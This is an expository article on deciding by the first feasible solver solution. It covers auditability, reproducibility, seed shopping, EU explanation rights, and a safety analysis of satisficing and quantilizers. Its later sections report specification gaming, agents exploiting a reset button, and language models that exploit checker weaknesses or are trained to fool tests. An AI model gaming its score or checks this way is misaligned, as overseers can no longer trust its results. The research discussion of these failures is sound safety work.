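Whether a published order is fair depends on the reason for it. Many people would accept giving priority to the kidney patients who have waited longest. Ordering by surname is easy to check but has no comparable justification. If nobody can justify an order, the organization can draw one at random for each decision, which makes the rule random serial dictatorship again. Publishing how it generated the order would let others check the draw.

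### Showing people several options

Sometimes people can't state their criteria until they see the alternatives. Researchers in infrastructure planning and agricultural economics began generating alternative solutions in the 1970s. In modeling to generate alternatives, the analyst finds the best solution, sets a limit on how much worse another may be, and searches within that limit for solutions that look different. One version penalizes the variables that earlier solutions used, and another gives the variables random weights on each run.

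Crozier (2025), in *Modeling to Generate Alternatives for Robustness*, applied the method to choosing which power lines to switch on or off. Grid operators often use a simplified model of electricity flow, and in the 13 cases Crozier chose, that model's optimal solution was physically unworkable. Searching among other solutions with the same cost in the simplified model produced at least eight workable ones in every case. Each took at most about two seconds to generate and about as long to check.

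The more effective search method depended on the network. On the larger of two test networks, a search that penalized lines used in earlier solutions found at most one workable option per case, while a version that rewarded switching unused lines back on found three to six. On the smaller network, the first search found more than 20 per case and the second found at most one. Analysts therefore cannot rely on any single search to show the full range of options.

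Crozier also generated alternative schedules for power plants and flexible electricity users in a single period. With a tolerance of $100, the search found five distinct schedules, and with $10,000 it found 50. A person can easily compare five schedules, but 50 would probably need filtering, and whoever designs the filter would influence the decision.

Commercial solvers can also collect alternatives in a "solution pool", but Viens and colleagues note that users can't see how Gurobi and CPLEX choose what goes into it. A pool of ten rosters might all give the same nurse the Sunday shift, even if hundreds of other feasible rosters don't. The sorting procedure avoids this problem because it shows whether any feasible roster would give that nurse Sunday off.

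A manager who compares ten rosters with names on them may pick the one that suits a friend, and can always give some other reason for the choice. Lotteries avoid this risk. De Azevedo and Gölz cite the political theorists Oliver Dowlen and Peter Stone, who value random selection because it keeps improper reasons out of a choice between equally acceptable options. A hospital could get some of the benefits of both methods by removing the names before managers compare the rosters. If managers prefer one because it spreads night shifts more evenly, the analyst can add that criterion to the model and draw lots among the rosters that still tie.

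## Whether a first-feasible decision can be reproduced and audited

Removing the names from a roster makes favouritism harder, but a nurse who suspects it will still want someone to check. Suppose the admissions office has no scores, its solver returns AB, and D appeals. An auditor might ask whether AB satisfies the constraints, whether the same run gives AB again, and whether the office ran the solver once or reran it until it got a result it liked. D probably most wants to know why A and B got in instead. The office could answer any one of these questions without being able to answer the others.

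### Checking the outcome

The auditor can check AB by substituting it into the constraints. With *a* = *b* = 1 and *c* = *d* = 0, the office fills two places and admits at least one of A and B. The check doesn't require the solver, its settings or trust in the company that sells it. Even for a roster with thousands of constraints, a short program can test each one. The auditor still has to compare the constraints in the file with the office's policy, because an outcome can satisfy a mistyped constraint and still violate the policy.

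It is harder to check a claim that no outcome of some kind exists. "No roster satisfies these rules" and "no pair scores more than 170" are claims about every possible assignment, so no single assignment can prove them. Sometimes a short proof exists. With the office's scores of 90, 80, 80 and 70 and exactly two places, a pair's total is

90*a* + 80*b* + 80*c* + 70*d* = 80(*a* + *b* + *c* + *d*) + 10*a* − 10*d* = 160 + 10*a* − 10*d* ≤ 170.

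The same line shows that a pair with D can't total more than 160, so the office could prove to D that no optimal pair includes D.

Larger problems rarely have one-line proofs, so some solvers can keep a proof log. A SAT solver that does this records each clause it learns, and a separate, much simpler program checks that each clause follows from the earlier ones. If the log ends with an empty clause, which nothing can satisfy, the constraints have no solution. The auditor then has to trust only the checking program. For a problem with an objective, a log can show that no solution is better than the best one found. Logs can be enormous, and checking one can take as long as the original search.

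The first-feasible rule avoids this work because it doesn't require any claim about the outcomes the solver didn't return. For the same reason, an auditor who has checked AB knows only that the office's rules permitted it.

### Replaying the run

To replay a run, the auditor needs a record of everything that could have changed the search.

| What to record | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Solver version | An update can change the heuristics and the default settings |
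| Seed and other settings | They steer the search |
| The model, with its variables and constraints in order | Order often breaks ties |
| Any hint or starting solution | The solver may return it or something close to it |
| Number of threads, and whether they run in a repeatable mode | Timing can affect which thread finishes first |
| Processor and operating system | Rounding can differ between them |
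| Any limit, in units of work | Clock time depends on what else the machine is doing |

Gurobi states that its solver returns the same solution by the same path if the model, settings, version and computer are all the same, even with several threads. But the same script and data can produce a model with its variables in a different order, because some Python data structures, such as sets, don't keep their items in a fixed order. This can prevent the solver from reproducing the result, so an office should save the model itself. Gurobi calculates a "fingerprint" for each model, which an auditor can use to check that two models match.

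A limit in seconds also makes a run hard to repeat. IBM warns that two CPLEX runs with the same time limit may get slightly different amounts of time, which can be enough to change the result. Gurobi offers a limit in work units instead. One unit is very roughly a second of computing on one thread, according to Gurobi's manual. The solver may run a little past the limit before it reaches a point where it can stop repeatably, so an auditor should reuse the original limit, not the amount of work the first run reported. A first-feasible run that stops by itself needs no limit, so it is easier to replay than a run that stops at a deadline.

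The hardware is harder to preserve. IBM explains that a different chip, operating system or compiler can change the rounding in CPLEX's calculations and make it return a different optimal solution. Zambara asked Gurobi about this in *Deterministic behaviour in different machines*, and a staff member replied that only an identical setup guarantees identical behaviour.

Users have run into most of these problems. Vromen (2021, *CPLEX CP*) needed to reproduce results from a known seed, but IBM's constraint solver returned one solution on a machine with 28 threads and others on machines with fewer. Setting the number of workers to eight on every machine solved the problem. Thomas B (2022, *Randomness in CP-SAT search*) ran CP-SAT with its default settings and got different solutions on the same PC. With one worker, the results on that PC were always the same, but another machine gave a different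 solution.

Sometimes the differences are very large. In *Extremely different results for same model*, Bobak ran one minimization model with the same seed on two cloud machines. The 32-core machine found a solution of value 4,841,408 within a minute and didn't improve on it in 48 hours. The 24-core machine found one of value 2,205.8 in about an hour. Gurobi's staff said that different machines will probably follow different paths, but that this gap seemed extreme. In *Big variance of performance with same randomseed*, another user reported that one of two machines with the same specification found a solution in minutes while the other found none in an hour. Results later varied even on a single machine. The user suspected overheating, but the thread ends without a diagnosis.

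An upgrade can change the seed without anyone noticing. *CPLEX Performance Variability* notes that, according to the manual, CPLEX's default seed changes with each release. If the office records only "default seed", an auditor can't tell which seed was used without the version number.

An appeal may arrive two years after the decision, when the office has replaced its computers. The office could prepare by repeating the run on a second machine right after the decision and recording whether the results match. If they don't, it will know that a later mismatch is not evidence of tampering.

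### When a language model proposes the plans

A decision is even harder to replay if a language model proposes plans and the office adopts the first one that passes a checker. A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and a setting called temperature controls how random each choice is. At temperature zero, the model always takes the highest-scoring token, so the same prompt ought to give the same plan every time.

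In practice, repeating a run often doesn't reproduce the decision. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) shows that a language model's results at temperature zero can differ between runs because of limited numerical precision. Fixing the seed is not always enough, because a seed controls only random draws, and there are none at temperature zero.

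The differences come from rounding, which can make a total depend on the order of the additions. If a calculator keeps three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds back to 1,000, and adding another 4 still gives 1,000. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. When two tokens have almost equal scores, a difference in the last digit can change which one the model picks, and everything it writes afterwards may then differ.

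Rounding alone doesn't explain why the order of additions changes between runs. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) recounts a 2025 explanation from Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which it adds numbers. The calculation can be repeatable for a given batch, but the user doesn't know which batch a request will join. The office's plan may therefore depend on how many other people were using the service at that moment. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy* (2026) reports that the effect is large enough to invalidate benchmark results when researchers ignore it.

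Engineers can remove the effect, but this slows the model somewhat. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) describes two methods. Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the calculations so that the batch no longer affects the output. Another project, LLM-42, checks the output and redoes it if necessary, but only for requests that need to be repeatable, so the slowdown depends on how many such requests there are. The paper concludes that exact reproducibility is a tractable engineering problem and not a fundamental limit. But an office that buys access to a model over the internet can't make these changes itself.

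The office can save every plan the model proposed, in order. An auditor can then run the checker on the saved plans and confirm that the office adopted the first one that passed, without running the model again. The auditor still wouldn't know whether the office ran only one session or ran several and saved the plans from the one it preferred.

### Seed shopping

The same doubt applies to ordinary solvers. A manager who wants a friend to have Sunday off can run the solver with one seed after another and keep the first roster that does it. If a favoured outcome appears with probability *p* in each run, and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* runs is

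1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

If a single run produces a given outcome with probability *p* = 0.2, ten private runs will produce it at least once 89% of the time. If the outcome appears in only one run in a hundred, a thousand runs will almost certainly produce it, which takes about 17 minutes at one second per run.

Replay cannot expose seed shopping, in which a manager runs the solver with different seeds and keeps the roster they prefer. That roster satisfies every constraint, and the auditor will get it again by entering the recorded seed. An auditor could find evidence of the discarded runs if the system logged every run somewhere the manager couldn't edit, but the manager could still try seeds on another computer.

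An unusual seed isn't proof of wrongdoing either, because people have honest reasons to try several. Gurobi advises users who are comparing settings or machines to repeat each run with different seeds, because a single run can be misleading. *CPLEX Performance Variability* suggests several short runs with different seeds, followed by a full run with the seed that did best. Here "best" means the lowest cost, so an organization can announce its method in advance, such as running seeds 1 to 10, adopting the cheapest roster, and settling ties in favour of the lower seed. A first-feasible procedure with no objective has no such measure, so once a run has produced a feasible roster, it is hard to think of a good reason to run the solver again before adopting one.

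Requiring the default seed would help only a little. The manager could still reorder the staff file, change the number of threads or add a constraint that rules nothing out, any of which can change the search. Some solvers return the same solution with every seed, as in the kidney exchange tests, but a dishonest manager would then try one of these other changes.

### Taking the seed from a public source

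*Accountable Algorithms* (2016), in which the computer scientist Joshua Kroll and co-authors summarize their work, calls for "procedural regularity". This means that an organization announces a rule beforehand and applies it consistently in every case. For a solver, the organization would fix everything else first and only then learn the seed:

1. The office closes the file and fixes the model, code, solver version, settings and hardware.
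2. It publishes a commitment to all of them. This is a short code calculated from the files, which would almost certainly come out differently if anyone changed a single character.
3. It names a future public event that will supply the seed, such as next Saturday's national lottery numbers, and a formula for turning the result into a seed.
4. After the event, it runs the solver once and adopts the outcome.
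5. It opens the files to an auditor, who checks them against the commitment and replays the run.

A commitment reveals almost nothing about the files but prevents the office from replacing them later. The office should add a long random string to the files before calculating the code. Otherwise, someone could guess what the files contain and check the guess against the code.

Boing Boing's *An accountable algorithm for running a secure random checkpoint* (2012) describes a proposal for airport security in which the agency commits to a secret number each morning and then rolls dice in public. The sum of the two determines which travellers it searches. Travellers can't predict the result because they don't know the secret number, and the agency can't control it because it committed to that number before rolling the dice. At the end of the day, the agency reveals the secret number so anyone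 can check the searches.

Publishing the source code is not enough to make a decision auditable. Writing for LSE, Kroll explains that a computerized lottery may draw its randomness from things like the time of day or mouse movements, which nobody can recreate later. Even someone with all the code then can't confirm that the right person won. Bonneau (2017), in *Public randomness, blockchains, and delay functions*, uses the failed 2012 visa lottery to argue for random draws that outsiders can verify.

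Suppose the solver's seed comes from one public roll of a die, so only six seeds are possible. Before committing to a file, a dishonest office could run all six seeds on many different orderings of it. If each run has an independent 20% chance of producing the favoured outcome, about one ordering in 59 will produce it for at least four of the six seeds. An office that tries 200 orderings has a 97% chance of finding such an ordering, and it can then commit to that file and roll the die in public. To prevent this, the public source should supply a long number, and the office should use it both to shuffle the file and to seed the solver.

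The office must also say beforehand when it may cancel a run. If it can discard one result it dislikes by claiming a technical fault and then run the solver again, the chance of getting the outcome it wants can rise from 20% to 36%. Cancelling is sometimes right, as it was for the visa lottery, but someone outside the office should probably approve it.

A public seed prevents an organization from trying seeds until it gets the outcome it wants, but it doesn't give people equal chances, because the solver may still return some outcomes more often than others. An organization that must give people equal chances can instead use the public number to draw from a lottery over solutions, as the organizers of the Michigan assembly did when they drew three digits live.

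### Whether "it was found first" explains a refusal

A person can be refused without learning why, even when the decision procedure was run honestly. Princeton CITP's *Accountable Algorithms* describes a checkpoint that always searches people on a secret list and searches everyone else with a probability of 5%. Cryptography would let a traveller verify that the agency had followed this rule without revealing whether they were searched because of the list or by chance. An airport may need that secrecy, but it leaves the traveller without an explanation.

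European law sometimes requires an explanation. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act applies when an organization uses a high-risk AI system to make a decision that significantly affects someone. According to the European Commission's *Article 86*, a person who believes the decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights can demand a clear explanation of the system's role and of "the main elements of the decision taken". The high-risk areas include education and employment, so the admissions example could qualify. The article excludes systems for critical infrastructure, such as electricity grids.

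It is unclear whether an ordinary solver counts as an AI system. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) list "search and optimisation methods" among AI techniques. But they exclude programs based on classical heuristics, such as a chess program, and systems that speed up traditional optimization methods. A roster solver resembles both. The 2026 amendments to the Act, in the text from the Council of the EU (2026), include a category for "AI systems based on search and optimisation". This suggests that the Act covers some such systems, but the category appears in a list for the bodies that certify AI systems and doesn't settle which ones are covered.

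The timetable is also uncertain. The amendments, known as the AI Omnibus, took effect on July 27, 2026, according to Kowalski (2026), in *AI Act*. They postponed the main rules for high-risk systems in areas such as education and employment from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. They did not postpone the chapter that contains Article 86. The law firm briefing *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) says the remaining provisions apply from August 2, 2026, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* gives that date for the right to an explanation.

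The right therefore already exists in law, but the rules that classify a system as high-risk are among those postponed. If a high-risk system is already in use before the postponed rules start, then under another amended provision the Act will apply to its operator only if the system's design later changes significantly. Public authorities have until August 2, 2030 to bring such systems into compliance. Together, these provisions suggest that few people could rely on Article 86 before December 2027, and that it might not cover an unchanged private system even then, though a court could interpret the provisions differently.

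The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, is a more immediate source of rights. It entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of significant, fully automated decisions. Article 86 applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right, and AlgoSoc argues that it may have limited practical effect for this reason. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025) summarizes the court's ruling on what the GDPR requires, in a case about a customer refused a phone contract costing €10 a month. The organization must describe the procedure it actually applied so that the person can understand which of their data was used and how. It may be appropriate to say how different data would have changed the result. datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring* points out that neither handing over an algorithm nor giving a detailed account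 of every step is enough. If the organization says that the information is a trade secret, it must give the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see.

"The solver found AB first" would fail this test, because D couldn't learn from it which data mattered or how. The office might pass by writing that five pairs met its rules, that the program worked down the list in order of application and admitted each person it could, and that D was fourth. It could add that D would have been admitted if D had been first on the list. D could understand that letter and would have good grounds to challenge it. The office can meet its duty to explain without having had a good reason for its decision, though it may have to admit that it had none.

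The office can write that letter only if its solver works that way. With a modern solver, nobody may be able to say why AB came first, and a log of 100,000 search steps would be accurate but wouldn't help D. Reruns with different data can also mislead. If the office lowers D's score slightly and the solver now admits D, the change may only have altered how the solver broke a tie. The office could then truthfully tell D that a lower score would have meant a place, but that would be an absurd explanation. A lottery is much easier to explain, because the office can state each applicant's chance and show how it drew the result.

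### A fixed run compared with human discretion

Defenders of the first-feasible rule can argue that the alternatives are harder to audit. Nobody can replay an admissions officer's judgment or easily detect favouritism in it. With an explicit objective, whoever sets the weights for seniority and family duties can adjust them until the people they favour win. A fixed solver run makes both kinds of favouritism harder. P2P Foundation's *Accountable Algorithms* quotes the argument that accountability is "trivial" if an algorithm is deterministic and public and all its inputs are known, because anyone can run it and compare the results.

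If the office commits to its model and settings before it knows who will apply, it can't tailor them to a friend, whereas most committees can't prove that they didn't favor one. This is a good argument against unrecorded discretion, but a weaker one against discretion in general, since an officer can notice facts that the model leaves out, answer questions and change a decision on appeal.

The comparison with a contested objective is less convincing. Weights in a published objective are easy to manipulate, but also easy to see and dispute. A fixed search order can have the same effect as an objective that values the first person in the file more than everyone else combined. Leaving out the objective therefore replaces the contested judgment with one that nobody made and that few people would accept if they saw it written down.

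A procedure can also pass an audit and still treat someone badly. For example, an auditor who checks one week at a time would find nothing wrong in a year of rosters that assign the same nurse to work every Sunday.

The defence also compares the fixed run only with methods that are hard to audit. A canonical solution is easier to check, because an auditor can confirm it with any correct solver and doesn't need the original version, thread count or chip. A lottery with a public seed takes more preparation, but anyone who has the list of outcomes and their probabilities can verify the draw by hand. An organization that chose a fixed solver run for auditability could therefore make its decisions easier to audit by switching to either of these methods.

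## Whether stopping at the first solution limits optimization

Some designers stop a search early for safety. Suppose a hospital asks for the cheapest roster, but its cost formula leaves out on-call duty. A solver that keeps searching until it proves a roster is the cheapest will put as much work as possible on call, because that work is free under the formula. A solver that stops at the first roster that satisfies the staffing rules might return the same roster, but the missing cost doesn't make it search for one like that.

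### Maximizing, satisficing and mild optimization

The economist Herbert Simon thought that maximizing, or looking for the option with the highest value of some function, was a poor description of real decisions. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) recounts his argument that people and machines decide with limited information, computing resources and time, and that their rationality has to be judged against those limits. Simon proposed satisficing instead, which means accepting an option that meets a set standard. The first-feasible rule is a form of satisficing in which the constraints are the standard.

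Mild optimization means doing a task well enough without searching hard for extreme ways of doing it. Arbital's *Mild optimization* gives the example of an AI asked to paint one car pink. A mild optimizer paints one car and stops. A system can satisfice without being mild, because satisficing determines which results it accepts, not how far it goes to get one.

The case for stopping early rests on Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to become less reliable once people or machines optimize for it. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) collects examples. A program that learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners raised its score by circling to hit the same boost repeatedly, and never finished the race. Programs meant to evolve walking creatures produced ones with large legs that fell over, because falling counted as speed.

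*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) describes this effect without assuming any particular search method. It uses the equation *G* = *M* + *ξ*, where *G* is what the designer wants, *M* is the measure, and *ξ* is the difference between them. The paper represents optimization by considering only outcomes where *M* exceeds a threshold *m*, then raising *m*. In the "strong" form of Goodhart's law, the average of *G* falls as *m* rises.

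In this model, a loose constraint is a low threshold that puts little pressure on the measure, which supports the argument for stopping early. But a demanding constraint is a high threshold, which can do the same damage as maximizing even if the system accepts the first outcome that passes.

### Extreme ways to meet a threshold

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky objects that an AI with a modest goal could still use up enormous resources pursuing it. Suppose an AI scores 1 if at least one car is pink and 0 otherwise, and it maximizes its expected score. Painting more cars can't raise the score above 1, but the AI can never be quite certain that it has succeeded. It would therefore prefer a plan with a 99.99% chance of success to one with a 99.9% chance, and spare cars, extra paint and guards might all raise the chance a little further.

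A true satisficer would avoid this by accepting any plan with, say, at least a 95% chance of success. According to Arbital, this rule permits mild plans but also extreme ones, because a 99.999999% chance is also above 95%. If the search reaches an extreme plan first, a first-feasible solver will adopt it.

An agent can also satisfy the constraints by building a maximizer. Suppose the hospital asks an AI agent for any roster that costs less than $100,000. The agent might find it easier to have a solver find the cheapest roster than to write one itself. The result would meet the limit but put as much work as possible on call, although the hospital never asked for the minimum. Arbital describes satisficing as consistent but not stable because a satisficer can approve of building either another satisficer or a maximizer. This can happen with a system that writes programs or directs other agents,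 but not with a roster solver whose variables only represent shifts.

A cap on the reward doesn't ensure good behaviour during training either. In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) trained simulated agents to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The agents also earned rewards for relieving "needs" that grew over time, but these rewards could total at most 0.75 per attempt. When Metoyer added a button that reset the needs without any work, agents learned the task in only 2 of 80 training runs, compared with 71 of 80 without the button.

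On all 200 layouts that Metoyer checked, finishing the task earned more than any strategy that did not finish it, so the agents had not found a better strategy. The best strategies pressed the button only once or twice, but the learning method failed to find them, and the agents' actions stayed close to random. A penalty of 0.1 per press restored learning in every run of one version of the task. The cap limited what the agents could gain from the button, but the button still ruined their training.

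### A bound for repeated draws

The safety argument can be proved for one form of the first-feasible rule. This form needs a trusted base distribution, a source of plans that seldom produces a harmful one. For the hospital, this might be the rosters that experienced managers would write. The system draws plans from the source one at a time until one meets the constraints, then carries out that plan.

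Let *D*(*x*) be the probability that one draw produces plan *x*, and let *f* be the feasible share, the probability that one draw satisfies the constraints. A feasible plan *x* can win on the first draw with probability *D*(*x*), on the second with probability (1 − *f*)*D*(*x*), and so on. Its total probability is

*D*(*x*) · [1 + (1 − *f*) + (1 − *f*)² + …] = *D*(*x*) / *f*.

Plans that break a constraint have probability zero, and every other plan has its base probability multiplied by 1/*f*.

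Now let *h*(*x*) be the harm from carrying out plan *x*, which is never negative, and let *H* be the average harm of a plan drawn from the base distribution. Restricting the distribution can remove some of the harm but multiplies the rest by 1/*f*, so

expected harm ≤ *H* / *f*.

Suppose one base plan in a million is disastrous and 1% of base plans are feasible. The system then needs 100 draws on average to find a feasible plan. Multiplying those 100 draws by the one-in-a-million chance that each is disastrous gives a chance of disaster of at most one in 10,000.

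The actual risk depends on how many disastrous plans the constraints let through. If all of them pass, the risk is one in 10,000. If disastrous plans pass at the same 1% rate as other plans, the risk stays at one in a million, and if none pass, it is zero.

The designer can also limit the number of draws. With at most *n* draws, the chance of carrying out any given plan is at most *n* times its base probability, so the expected harm is at most *nH* if doing nothing is harmless. With ten draws, the risk in this example is at most one in 100,000. But the system would find a feasible plan only about 10% of the time, and the rest of the time the hospital would have to write the roster another way.

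The bound is only as reliable as the evidence for *H*. If the hospital has 10,000 past rosters and none was disastrous, it can be 95% confident only that the base rate is below about 3 in 10,000. With a feasible share of 1%, that gives a bound of 3%. To show with the same confidence that the base rate is below one in a million, the hospital would need about three million rosters without a disaster.

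### Taylor's quantilizer

Jessica Taylor had already proved a bound of this form for a design called a quantilizer, which she presented at a workshop in 2016. *New paper* (2015), from MIRI, the research institute where Taylor worked, explains that a quantilizer ranks the actions in a base distribution by expected utility and picks at random from the top fraction *q*. The base distribution might weight each action by how likely a human is to take it.

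Repeated draws produce a quantilizer when the only constraint is that a plan must score in the top *q* of the base distribution. The feasible share is then *q*, and each plan that passes has probability *D*(*x*)/*q* of being chosen. This matches Carey's formula for a quantilizer, apart from an adjustment when several plans tie at the cutoff. The bound also matches Taylor's. On average, drawing from the top 10% does at most 10 times as much harm as drawing from the whole base distribution, and drawing from the top 1% does at most 100 times as much.

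Taylor also proved that a quantilizer has the highest expected utility of any rule that multiplies no action's probability by more than 1/*q*, as *When to use quantilization* explains. Constraints that only rule out bad rosters can leave the same share of rosters feasible, and so give the same bound on harm, but the average score will usually be lower because they don't select for it.

A smaller *q* improves the measured score but allows more harm that the designer can't measure. Carey's guarantee is that if the base distribution's average hidden loss is at most *k*, and there are no hidden benefits, a quantilizer's true performance is at least its average score minus *k*/*q*. The table uses invented scores and *k* = 1.

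| Fraction *q* | Average score | Largest hidden loss | Guaranteed performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (copy the base distribution) | 50 | 1 | 49 |
| 0.1 | 70 | 10 | 60 |
| 0.01 | 80 | 100 | −20 |

Choosing from the top 10% has the best guarantee here. If scores rose more slowly, simply copying the base distribution would be better.

Hidden benefits can break the guarantee. Suppose some of the managers' rosters pair new nurses with experienced ones, which prevents accidents, and others have new nurses work alone. The hidden effects could average close to zero because the good and bad rosters cancel out. If the rosters without pairing are cheaper, selecting for low cost will keep the harmful rosters and discard the beneficial ones. Carey proves that when hidden gains and losses can both be unlimited, only copying the base distribution has any guarantee.

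Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with deliberately flawed scores, using human play as the base distribution. The maximizers exploited the flaws in all three. In one, a robot that should have hopped forward earned a high score for leaning and then fell over. The quantilizers did better than the maximizers at the intended tasks, but only one, which used the top 1% of the hopping demonstrations, did substantially better than a program that copied all the human play. On the other two tasks, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than copying.

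Quantilizers also address the objection about building a maximizer. If the people behind the base distribution would almost never hand a task to a maximizer, a quantilizer is also unlikely to do so. With *q* = 0.01, a quantilizer has at most a one in 100,000 chance of taking an action that they would take once in ten million decisions. *Embedded Agency* (2019) cautions that a quantilizer that builds or improves other agents has no special reason to make them quantilizers. It may be unlikely to build a different kind of agent, but the bound doesn't apply to what that agent does afterwards.

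### Why a systematic solver has no such bound

Let *t* be the largest factor by which a decision procedure raises any plan's probability relative to the base distribution. The expected harm is then at most *tH*. With repeated draws, *t* is at most 1/*f*. A solver that always returns the same plan *x* gives it a probability of 1, so *t* = 1/*D*(*x*), where *D*(*x*) is the plan's base probability. If the managers would write that roster once in a trillion attempts, *t* is a trillion and the bound is useless.

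In the pharmacy example, assistants may work only if the pharmacist is there, but the constraints omit the requirement that the shop be open. Suppose that managers would leave the shop empty in one roster out of a million, and that half of their rosters satisfy the written constraints. Drawing rosters at random from the managers' distribution until one satisfies the constraints would then leave the shop empty at most once in 500,000 decisions. A solver that starts with the pharmacist and tries "absent" first would leave it empty every time. Both procedures use the same constraints and stop at the first feasible solution they find.

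A simplex solver can return an extreme solution when it stops at a corner of the feasible set, such as one that gives a single district the whole budget. Randomizing the search doesn't solve the problem, because the solver draws from a distribution created by its ties and heuristics, which nobody has reason to trust. Even a uniform draw from the feasible set may be a poor base distribution, since most feasible rosters may be ones no manager would consider.

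The lack of a bound doesn't mean that a solver's roster is dangerous. When there are billions of possible rosters, any single one is improbable, even an ordinary one. Stopping early adds no assurance that the roster is safe, but people can still inspect it before using it, and in a small, well-understood problem the constraints may cover everything that could go wrong.

The bound for repeated draws also weakens as the constraints become tighter. Suppose half of base plans satisfy any one rule, and the rules are independent. With one rule, expected harm can be at most twice the base level. With ten, only one plan in 1,024 passes, and the limit rises to 1,024 times the base level. Whether the real risk rises depends on which plans the rules exclude. A rule that bans 16-hour shifts may remove dangerous rosters, while a rule that demands a lower cost may remove mostly safe ones.

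*Embedded Agency* warns that quantilization gives its user a knob that seems to improve performance as the risk grows, until the system fails, possibly without warning. Tightening a cost limit works the same way. The hospital might lower its limit by 1% every month and see only savings, until nearly all the rosters that still meet the limit do so only because the on-call cost is left out.

When a system acts in steps, the limits on how much each step can raise a probability multiply. Suppose an agent takes ten steps and redraws each one until it passes a check that 10% of proposals pass. Each step can raise a probability tenfold, so a particular sequence of ten steps can become up to 10^10 times as likely as in the base distribution. Checking complete plans instead of single steps avoids this if a reasonable share of complete plans pass. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends quantilizers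 to sequences of decisions and shows that the right policy can be computed in time that grows polynomially, not exponentially, with the size of the problem.

### Language models that try until a checker accepts

Many systems built on language models already sample repeatedly, for example by having the model write programs until one passes a set of tests. The base distribution is the distribution of programs the model writes for a given prompt. If the attempts are independent, the bound holds even though individual attempts are hard to reproduce.

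Several common designs violate the assumptions. Some systems show the model the checker's error messages before the next attempt, so later drafts come from a different distribution and may exploit the checker's weaknesses. Some let the model act on the world while it works, so even a draft that fails the check can do harm. If training has taught the model to fool tests, harmful drafts may not be rare.

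The bound also doesn't help with ordinary mistakes, because they are too common. If a model gets 30% of answers wrong and 10% of its answers pass the check, the bound on the error rate is 300%. For these mistakes, the accuracy of the checker matters more than the number of attempts.

Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives an exact formula. Let *p* be the chance that an attempt is correct, *τ* the chance that the checker accepts a correct answer, and *φ* the chance that it accepts a wrong one. Then *a* = *τp* is the chance that an attempt is both correct and accepted, and *s* = *τp* + *φ*(1 − *p*) is the chance that it is accepted at all. With up to *N* attempts, the chance of ending with a correct answer is

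(*a*/*s*) · [1 − (1 − *s*)<sup>*N*</sup>].

Suppose *p* = 0.2, *τ* = 0.9 and *φ* = 0.1. A single attempt succeeds 18% of the time. Allowing up to five attempts raises the success rate to 54%, and allowing up to 20 raises it to 69%. Further attempts add almost nothing, because 31% of accepted answers are wrong however many attempts are allowed.

Adding more checkers helps only if they make different mistakes. Iyengar found that a third of 11,015 wrong answers to problems from MATH-500, a mathematics test, were accepted by at least six of eight AI judges. Taking the majority of nine judgments instead of relying on one changed the success rate by between −0.3 and +0.1 percentage points. On GPQA, a set of science questions where the judges' errors overlapped less, using nine judgments raised the success rate by up to 4.8 points.

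Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, tested the same approach on programming problems. Each model wrote programs until one passed a basic set of tests, and the researchers then used a more thorough set to check whether that program was correct. Programs that passed the basic tests were more likely to be wrong if a weaker model had written them. For some models, even unlimited attempts could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o, the strongest model in the comparison.

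Iyengar measured a different error rate and found the opposite trend. Wrong programs were more likely to pass the basic tests when a stronger model wrote them, with 1.5% passing for a weak model and 31% for GPT-4o. Both findings can be true because strong models write fewer wrong programs. Suppose that all correct programs pass, and that the weak model is right 10% of the time and the strong one 90%. About 12% of the weak model's accepted programs are then wrong, compared with 3% of the strong model's.

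Iyengar found that stopping at the first accepted answer was about as successful as using the whole budget on each problem and choosing at random among the accepted answers, and it cost 5% to 25% less.

Stroebl and colleagues also show why the system should sometimes stop with no answer. They gave a correct program 1 point and a wrong program that passed the tests a penalty of between 0 and 8 points. A system that found nothing acceptable scored 0. When wrong programs were penalized, the best limit was often fewer than ten attempts, and for some weak models it was zero, even though extra attempts didn't lower the score.

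Easy problems usually produce an accepted program early, so later attempts go mostly to hard problems, where an accepted program is more likely to be wrong. If a wrong program does four times as much harm as a correct one does good, using an accepted program is worthwhile only if it is correct more than 80% of the time. Limiting the number of attempts therefore prevents many of these late mistakes and caps the risk of rare disasters at *nH*.

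### What happens when the system keeps the best answer

Best-of-*N* sampling is an alternative to accepting the first answer that passes. The system generates *N* answers, scores them with a reward model, and keeps the one with the highest score. A larger *N* means more search, but it also makes the system more likely to choose an answer that scores well because of a flaw in the reward model.

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, measured the effect with a small language model and up to 512 answers per question. Accuracy rose at first and then fell. They also tested a correction called caution, which uses a second network trained to predict the reward model's internal representations of typical answers. The network predicts badly when an answer is unusual, and the system subtracts a penalty for that error from the answer's score.

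| Test | Highest accuracy at any *N* | Accuracy at *N* = 512 | With caution, *N* = 512 | Caution alone, *N* = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 79.3% | 71.5% | 81.1% | 80.3% |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 11.5% | 8.5% | 10.1% | 11.9% |
| BBH-Hard (varied reasoning) | 17.3% | 1.7% | 11.0% | 22.1% |

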